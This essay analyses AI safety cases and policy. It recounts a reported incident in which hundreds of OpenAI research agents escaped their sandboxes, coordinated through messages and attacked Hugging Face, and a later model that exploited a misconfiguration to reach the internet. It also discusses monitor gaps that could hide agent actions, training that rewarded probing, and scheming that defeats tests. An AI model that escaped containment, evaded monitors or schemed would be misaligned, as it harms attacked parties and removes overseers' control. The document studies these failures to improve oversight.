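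OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, a security company, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently studied the agents' behaviour. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

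### The assumption that failed

The damage was far from catastrophic, but the incident is a good check on the reasoning that a safety case would have needed. Any argument for running these tests would have depended on containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and if nothing could get out, the agent's behavior inside mattered much less. The assumption that nothing could get out was false, and OpenAI had few other safeguards in place when containment failed.

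OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards in these tests. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure in the same tests. The monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover these tests either. OpenAI says that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because by then the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

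Containment also depends on how the model behaves. A sandbox that would hold against an agent that never tests its limits may fail against hundreds of agents that keep trying and share what they find. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then rewarded some of them. This fits the company's conclusion, reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

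Testing one agent at a time would also have missed the danger of many copies working together, which Clymer and colleagues had warned about in 2024. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but this adds little support to a safety case when hundreds of others went ahead.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it did so because developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for evidence of better behaviour in smaller runs. According to *Path to Astra*, the hold ended on 28 August.

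The new rules required monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert suggested a serious violation, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

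On 20 September, another research model exploited a configuration mistake to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had cut off internet access and used teams of its own agents to attack the new defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down.

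This is better evidence than a red team's failure to find anything, because it shows that the attackers were capable. But it also shows that the defences still had serious holes after the August overhaul. OpenAI concluded only that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may remain, and difficulty is poor protection against an agent that rarely gives up. It would be more reassuring if equally capable agents attacked the repaired system and failed.

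The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier that year found several more weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

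### OpenAI's guidelines for training

During the second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that the documents can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

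The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The main aim in alignment training is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour by accident. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model cheat, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The developer also keeps the model's written reasoning out of training and tracks whether the model can tell it is being tested. For containment, the developer puts several barriers around the model, keeps attacking them to find gaps, and keeps tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitoring has to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means some false alarms.

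卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The safety case must be complete before a run starts or continues.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
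4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The last two steps address what went wrong in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Under the guidelines, an unanswered alert stops the run, whereas in July the agents continued until somebody intervened. The rule works only if the monitor raises an alert and gives it high priority.

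Clymer and colleagues recommend a "risk case" similar to the dissent report, but they want independent experts to write it. An employee may know the system better than any outsider, but works for a company that wants the run to go ahead. To counter this pressure, OpenAI makes senior leaders responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and considers this in their performance reviews.

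Pausing a training run does not undo what the model has already contributed to other projects. A misaligned model may have written training data for other models or graded their answers. OpenAI therefore wants to be able to trace every such use and remove the effects, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026).

Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can also see the safety case, and auditors must get enough access to check its claims. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose first assessments cover training and internal use. Mowshowitz describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and one claim it will check is that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI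 can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

He is more doubtful that the guidelines amount to a safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he worries about relying on a list of known risks, and says that even full compliance would not satisfy him for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This last proposal seems clearly right, because a blocked attempt may show that containment works but is also evidence that the model is not aligned. A safety case that claims both containment and alignment has to record both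 results.

### From research to release

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how OpenAI handles the later stages. A model moves from research to employee use and then to release, and needs a safety review before each move. During research, when the company knows least about the model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Employees and customers need a model that can do practical work, so OpenAI gives it wider access and relies more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

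This order is sensible, but it makes the argument rely more on alignment just as the model gains more opportunities to do harm. Evidence from the sandbox cannot fully replace evidence about behaviour outside it, especially if the model can recognise a test. Monitoring still covers all internal uses that involve tools, but it depends on monitorability, which can fall from one model to the next.

OpenAI has also started to enforce its safety cases through software. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that gives every research task an identifier. The software that runs a model must get permission from this service before the model produces any output, and any task in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. A monitor can order the service to stop a task, which halts the model within 35 seconds. If the service fails,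 frontier research models cannot run until it is working again. This makes it harder for a team to start a run before its justification is approved, but software can check only that somebody approved the justification, not whether it is sound.

### Keeping the argument up to date

A model changes throughout training, so a safety case written at the start of a run may soon be out of date. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated way to keep it current, adapted from work on self-driving cars. The developer ties claims in the safety case to indicators, which are measurements with set limits. If a measurement goes outside its limit, the claim it supports is no longer established, and neither is any larger claim that depends on it. The developer then has to find new evidence, change the system or stop.

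An indicator can justify reopening the argument even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1% chance that its containment has failed in a given week. An alert would go off in 90% of the weeks when containment had failed and, by mistake, in 5% of the weeks when it had not. After an alert,

P(failed | alert) = 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

A safety case that allowed for a 1% chance of containment failure does not hold when the chance is 15%, even though the containment is still probably working.

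A dynamic safety case for the work that led to the Hugging Face attack might have used the following indicators. The claims and limits are illustrative, and the last column comes from OpenAI's account.

| Claim | Indicator and limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents cannot reach the internet | No unauthorised connections | First connection on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in |
| Agents with separate tasks do not communicate | No unauthorised messages | First message on 12 May, 60 days before the break-in |
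| Training does not encourage agents to probe the company's systems | No increase in probing | An increase, which OpenAI found only afterwards |
| Staff would hear of an attack in time to stop it | Reasoning monitors cover every test with tools | They did not cover these tests |

The first message was only a request for a missing file, and a developer might have excused it. The connection on 26 May would have been much harder to excuse because it directly contradicted the claim that made the other precautions seem less necessary. The developer would have had to suspend every run that relied on that claim. Before restarting the tests in July, it would have needed evidence that agents could no longer get out. The security team's rebuild of the affected service would not have been enough, and agents did get out again within days of the restart.

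Although the right indicators are easy to choose after an incident, an OpenAI team saw two of these signs in late May without any special system for finding them. The company had no rule linking what the team saw to the decision to keep running the agents, and a dynamic safety case would have provided one.

The method is weaker against an agent that can avoid being measured. An indicator showing zero violations supports a claim only if the monitor would have recorded any that occurred, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found could have hidden hundreds. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that its monitors work, which the developer could test by staging violations and counting how many the monitors miss. Even if the monitors work, no indicator will prompt a review of a danger that the original safety case left out. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the first version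 right matters most, particularly for the most severe risks.

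## How much confidence can a safety case justify?

A developer can state a very low risk in a safety case and still be wrong, because an assumption is false or because nobody thought of a particular danger. A reader therefore has to consider both the stated risk and the chance that the argument for it is unsound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the distinction with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% measures how far to trust the prediction.

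### The floor under a stated risk

Barrett and colleagues do not give a formula for combining the two numbers. The simplest is a weighted average:

overall risk = (1 − u) × r + u × q

Here r is the stated risk, u is the chance that the argument is unsound, and q is the risk if it is. Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in 100,000, and there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on q:

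| Risk if the argument is unsound | Overall risk (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The claim of 1 in 100,000 holds only in the last row, where the model would be just as safe if the argument were wrong. A developer would need a separate argument to know that. In every other row, the overall risk is at least u × q, however low the stated risk is. If q is 1 in 100, lowering the stated risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million leaves the overall risk at about 1 in 2,000.

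The developer can lower the floor by checking the argument more thoroughly, which reduces u, or by adding safeguards that don't depend on the same assumptions, which reduces q. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI relied on containment and had few other safeguards in case it failed, so q was high. If q stayed at 1 in 100, a developer who wanted to reach an overall risk of 1 in 100,000 by checking alone would need to be at least 99.9% sure that the argument was sound, even if the stated risk were zero.

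### Putting numbers on an argument

Barrett and colleagues assess confidence with Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the last and strong evidence supports the lowest-level claims. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. The developer must refute each defeater or change the system or the argument. Minor doubts that remain go on a list, and someone has to decide whether the risk they leave is acceptable.

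The researchers applied this to the AI Security Institute's cyber template, in which the developer promises to take the model offline if a new kind of attack appears. They added invented details, including a claim that the developer could detect such an attack and shut the model down within seven days. Staff would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. For each of the three sub-claims, the developer needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence applies. It must also show that no time is lost between the stages, which makes seven components.

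If the components are independent and all of them must hold, the probability of the whole is their product. To be 95% sure of the seven-day claim, the developer needs a confidence p in each component such that

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%

A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities, gives almost the same answer. The methods differ more when confidence is low. If the pieces of evidence have illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and there is some doubt about the other components, multiplying gives 20% and adding up the doubts gives zero.

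A complete safety case has many more than seven components. If it had 100 and the developer was 99% sure of each, the developer could be only 37% sure that all of them held. Reaching 95% overall would require 99.95% confidence in each.

Under these calculations, a more thorough safety case can get a lower score. Splitting a vague claim into precise ones usually improves an argument, but each new claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to correct for this, so the result again depends partly on judgement. The developer can also look for separate arguments that support the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. But this holds only if the arguments don't share a weakness, and in practice they often do. In the seven-day example, all three stages might depend on the same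 staff and budget.

### Where the numbers come from

Some probabilities are easy to assign. The claim that the model scored below the pass mark is almost certain if the test log shows it. Probabilities are harder to assign to forecasts, such as the claim that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day.

To produce forecasts, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. The researchers also asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. It gave a 67% chance that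 developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a model down, and a 19% chance that models would scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities. The other six estimates were between 62% and 73%.

If the defeaters were independent, these figures would leave about a 0.03% chance that none of the eight held. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the template to remove or weaken most of the defeaters, so this estimate does not describe a finished safety case. The figures are also less reliable than their small variation over ten runs suggests, because copies of one model share its blind spots and may give the same wrong answer. Success at forecasting ordinary events is also weak evidence that the panel can forecast unprecedented ones.

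Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantifying confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems, which is a serious limitation for safety cases about catastrophe.

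The developer also can't be sure that its monitors would detect a novel attack. To accept that doubt, it would have to estimate the harm from attacks it can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on society's ability to withstand such attacks.

The numbers are more useful for comparisons. A developer can calculate which of two arguments leaves less doubt, or which defeater would weaken the argument most if it held, and investigate that one first. In the seven-day example, the developer would start with the claim that has 60% support, because improving support for the other claims could not raise the total above 60%.

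### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1991) studied a similar problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They asked how long software would have to be tested to show that it was reliable enough for uses such as aircraft control. If the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, a system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to about 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

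Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the falling failure rate does not help enough. Butler and Finelli examined six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. Even if testing ran 1,000 times faster than normal use, and normal use meant only one input a minute, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 19 and 66 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a program that runs every second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as 1%. Nobody can establish independence by testing, because they would have to measure how often two versions fail together, and such failures are as rare as the system failures the test was meant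 to measure.

A developer that combines refusal training, classifiers and bans can likewise validly multiply their failure rates only if a prompt that fools one safeguard is no more likely than other prompts to fool the rest.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses an annual limit of one in ten million. By the usual rule for tests without failures, showing with 95% confidence that a frontier model meets this limit would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

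All these calculations assume that the inputs in testing resemble those in use, and Butler and Finelli also assume a constant chance of failure for each input. An adversary breaks both assumptions. If one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards, and ordinary users send a billion prompts a day, one would get through about every three years, provided their prompts were a random sample. An attacker studies the refusals, keeps whatever almost worked and tries variations. The average failure rate is little help in estimating how long this search would take. A prompt that works once may work every time, and anyone can copy it.

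Red teams imitate attackers' search for new methods, but nobody has a representative sample of the methods future attackers will invent. If the model is the adversary and can recognise tests, more hours of the same testing add almost no information.

### Greenblatt's estimate for very capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to overcome these difficulties if progress is fast. He thinks companies have less than a 20% chance of making "high-assurance" safety cases if, within four years, they build and use AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost any work that can be done remotely. Such a case would show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below about 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

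One obstacle is theft of the model's parameters, which the company would have to protect against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this in four years, especially without crippling its productivity.

The other obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt imagines that all the evidence turns out well, including the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. He gives this about a 15% chance, and even then he might still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To get from there to 0.25%, the developer needs more evidence. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is not scheming than if it is. The ratio required is the odds of scheming before the new evidence divided by the odds the developer wants to reach:

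(3 / 97) ÷ (0.25 / 99.75) ≈ 12.3

Greenblatt gives the figure as 13:1. The developer could instead use restrictions that make catastrophe less likely even if the model is scheming. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that these could not reduce the risk tenfold without unacceptable drawbacks. If that is independent of the other evidence, the chance of getting both the favourable evidence and the tenfold reduction is 15% × 60%, or 9%. Even with both, the risk would be about 0.3%. The limit must also cover theft and misuse by people. If only half of it were available for scheming risk, the required ratio would be about 25:1.

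AI might speed up the safety research. Under assumptions Greenblatt considers optimistic, earlier systems could add about six years' worth of work. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases of their own, since they could sabotage the research.

### Replies to Greenblatt

The estimate depends heavily on the starting probability, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Someone who thought scheming had a 0.5% probability after the same favourable evidence would need a ratio of only about 2:1. Greenblatt replies that safety researchers two to four times more optimistic than he is would still not expect to rule scheming out. Dividing his 3% by four gives 0.75%, which requires a ratio of about 3:1. That is much easier to reach than 13:1, but a developer would still need good evidence that a scheming model could not fake.

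Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four categories, is more hopeful. He thinks that with a couple of years of careful research, developers could become more than 90% confident, or perhaps 95%, that a superintelligent system is safe. They would start with a system they had good reason to trust and have it help build and check a slightly more capable one, which would do the same for the next. This answers the objection that people can't assess a superintelligent system directly. But each step adds doubt, and even 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance of error, 20 times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer does not expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI within the next five years.

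A better reply is that Greenblatt's estimate is about extremely capable AI, so it doesn't rule out a strong case for a weaker model or a closely confined one. Clymer thought companies could already give high assurance against the misuse of their models for chemical and biological weapons, because so much testing had failed to break their safeguards. That may be too optimistic, since failing to find a flaw proves little, but preventing misuse is a different problem from ruling out scheming.

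The estimate also doesn't show that a lower standard is safe. If a developer needs a 13:1 ratio and can't get it, an honest attempt at a safety case will fail, and the developer will learn that it can't justify the risk. Greenblatt's argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about what companies will manage than as an objection to asking them for safety cases.

### Confirmation bias and "paper safety"

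Greenblatt also worries that writing safety cases makes researchers think less clearly, because they set out to argue that a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues share this concern. People tend to seek evidence that confirms what they already believe, and a team that wants to release its model may choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose a safe model would pass the team's tests 95% of the time and a dangerous one would pass 60% of the time. A pass then raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only about 1.6.

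To counter this, Barrett and colleagues propose dividing the work as a court does. The developer makes the strongest argument it can for safety, while other people try to refute it. The team first attacks its own argument, partly by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Colleagues from elsewhere in the company then challenge it, followed by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

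The opposing biases may not cancel out, because the developer usually knows more and controls what outsiders can see. Still, even limited access can expose a mistake. METR's questions about Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to correct part of its report.

A safety case that nobody seriously challenges can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to get approval. The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the official review of the loss when warning that safety cases can degenerate into bureaucratic paperwork that does little to improve safety. The paper also acknowledges the criticism by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others that robust evidence for safety cases as a method of regulation is lacking.

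Engineers disagree about the remedy. Clymer and colleagues recommend accompanying the safety case with a "risk case" against the system. Feakins and colleagues object, pointing out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. This history doesn't show that using both would fail.

### What safety engineers would add

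Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases as AI researchers have practised them, and less to the original method, in which a team collects evidence about risk throughout development. They say safety cases for AI tend to omit a hazard log, which records each danger and who is responsible for reducing it. They also tend to omit documentation of what the developer did to reduce risk, and formal acceptance of the risk that remains.

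Feakins and colleagues disagree with the AI Security Institute about the role of the organisation. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture are relevant only for systems with limited capabilities. Feakins and colleagues think such arguments matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand.

One worked safety case starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developer has to present controls that apply during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every control.

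In the weapons example, the training data is too vast for the developer to remove every dangerous document, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The person responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including a greater tendency to flatter users, which is a side effect of the human feedback.

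This makes the sequence of decisions easy to follow, but it doesn't establish that the remaining risk is low. The example doesn't quantify the more important remaining risk, which is that someone still gets help with a weapon. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research as an example of risk reduction, in which training on safety rules cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold fall in tests is not a 10:1 likelihood ratio for safety, because the measured rate would also have fallen if the training had taught the model to hide its scheming.

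Habli and colleagues criticise frontier safety cases for treating a model's capabilities separately from any particular use. Their BIG argument is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded. Balanced means weighing safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. Integrated means connecting technical claims to the people and organisations that use the system, and grounded means relying on established safety practice. The argument about the model is only one part of the case, below arguments about the whole system and about who benefits and who bears the risk.

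In one of their examples, an AI system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The developers traced this hazard to how they had trained the model, and the rate fell to 8% after they changed the training. They could find and reduce the hazard because they knew what the system was for and what a dangerous output looked like.

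The developer of a general-purpose model often knows neither. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are a concern in any setting, and that designing for safety may be among the hardest goals for frontier models. Their method also includes separate confidence arguments at critical points in the safety case. For instance, the developer must explain why it believes it has found all the hazardous scenarios, which makes the largest source of doubt visible even if the developer can't remove it.

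### Safety cases or transparency?

Experts disagree about whether safety cases should be a priority. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which give the evidence and an estimate of the danger but need not conclude that the model is safe. He argues that people disagree so widely about the risks that evidence is more useful to them than a company's verdict. He also criticises tests that could support a safety case if the model passed but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it failed. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks safety researchers focus too much on methods that would require large sacrifices from companies or governments.

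Despite his work on safety cases, Clymer also favours risk reports for now, because they take less work and are politically easier to achieve. He still thinks constructing a safety case is valuable because it clarifies researchers' thinking. The exercise led him to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, one copy of a model might become hostile and persuade the others with the same argument that persuaded it. Supporters of a stronger role for safety cases reply that developers want to release models that may be unsafe, so they should have to argue that the models are safe enough.

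Risk reports seem better than safety cases when nobody knows how large the risk is. But if a company publishes only its evidence, readers have to guess how it got from that evidence to its estimate. The company could avoid this by listing the assumptions behind the estimate, its confidence in each one, and how dangerous the model would be if that assumption were false. Readers who disagreed with the company's confidence could then calculate their own lower bound on the risk.

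## Can a policy make developers stop when neither branch can be shown?

A failed safety case stops a developer only if the developer has promised to stop or the law requires it. Whether a policy has this effect depends on whether the developer must argue that its model is safe, who judges the argument, and what happens if the argument fails. The burden of proof matters most when tests show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. The developer can proceed with such a model if a regulator must prove danger to block it, but not if the developer must prove safety first.

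### What the companies have promised

By December 2025, twelve developers had published frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set conditions for halting development. Only six set both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. All twelve frameworks also included provisions for changing the policy, so a company can withdraw its commitment to halt when keeping it becomes expensive.

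Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to requiring a safety case. When a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", a company governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

OpenAI promises to document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. This is close to a safety case with a stated scope. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and if the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. But OpenAI decides what "too high" means, and it describes its decision about capability thresholds as a "holistic judgment". Its September guidelines also give several senior leaders a veto over training runs.

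Anthropic now relies mainly on risk reports, which can't fail the way a safety case can, and on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", its plans for improving its safeguards.

All three companies make the final decision themselves. ARI, an American policy group, cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that its own "High" cybersecurity rating for the model required. The allegation depends on a disputed reading of OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI needed no outside approval for its reading before the release.

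The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model offers the same help, the threshold might not apply to Meta's model, even if that model is just as dangerous. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. These fixed baselines are better because they stop a company from using other companies' dangerous releases to excuse its own.

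### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models.

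This argument is serious because a pause by one company among several equals may do little except change which company is ahead. But the new condition will rarely apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If every company paused only when it had a significant lead, none would be obliged to stop in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

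Developers still paused voluntarily after the change, although the newsletter Transformer had titled its article on it "The end of voluntary pauses". OpenAI paused training twice in the months after the article, and in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Companies evidently will accept delays of weeks, but none has been seen to accept a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders. A developer might need a delay that long if it could establish neither branch.

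### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to make a safety case. It requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code promise to send the EU's AI Office a justification for why a model's risks are acceptable, and to proceed only if they are. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

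The code also requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches its top tier must therefore add a higher one. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the top one closely matches the definition of "Critical" that GPT-6 Astra met in September. To satisfy the code for Astra, OpenAI would need to define a higher tier and explain what it would do if a model reached it.

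Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, so a model may already be in use when the Commission first examines it. The Act also gives the Commission much less power over a model that an American company uses only in the United States.

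American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves and do not have to show that a model is safe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and reports. Neither law requires developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a model.

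SB 53 gives a company's published promises some legal force. If OpenAI deployed a model after finding the model's remaining risk unacceptable, it would break its framework, and California could seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November.

It also matters which promises the company publishes for this purpose. OpenAI complies with SB 53 through a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a similar arrangement at Anthropic, saying the company wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another "for real". Having two documents isn't necessarily evasive, since a company may want to experiment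 beyond the legal minimum, but the law then enforces only that minimum.

At the federal level, companies have made only voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

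| Rule | Must the developer argue that the model is safe? | Who judges? | Can an authority block the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs the code | The developer, then the European Commission | Yes, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | No, it publishes a framework and reports | The developer | No approval power |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it publishes a framework and reports | The developer | No approval power |
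| White House accord | No, it adopts controls and an auditor | The company and its auditor | No |

In June, a US government order nevertheless led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. Without a published standard, a government may stop a safe model and miss a dangerous one. The policy researcher Helen Toner warned that testing and approval under such pressure could be rushed, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). She suggests regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them.

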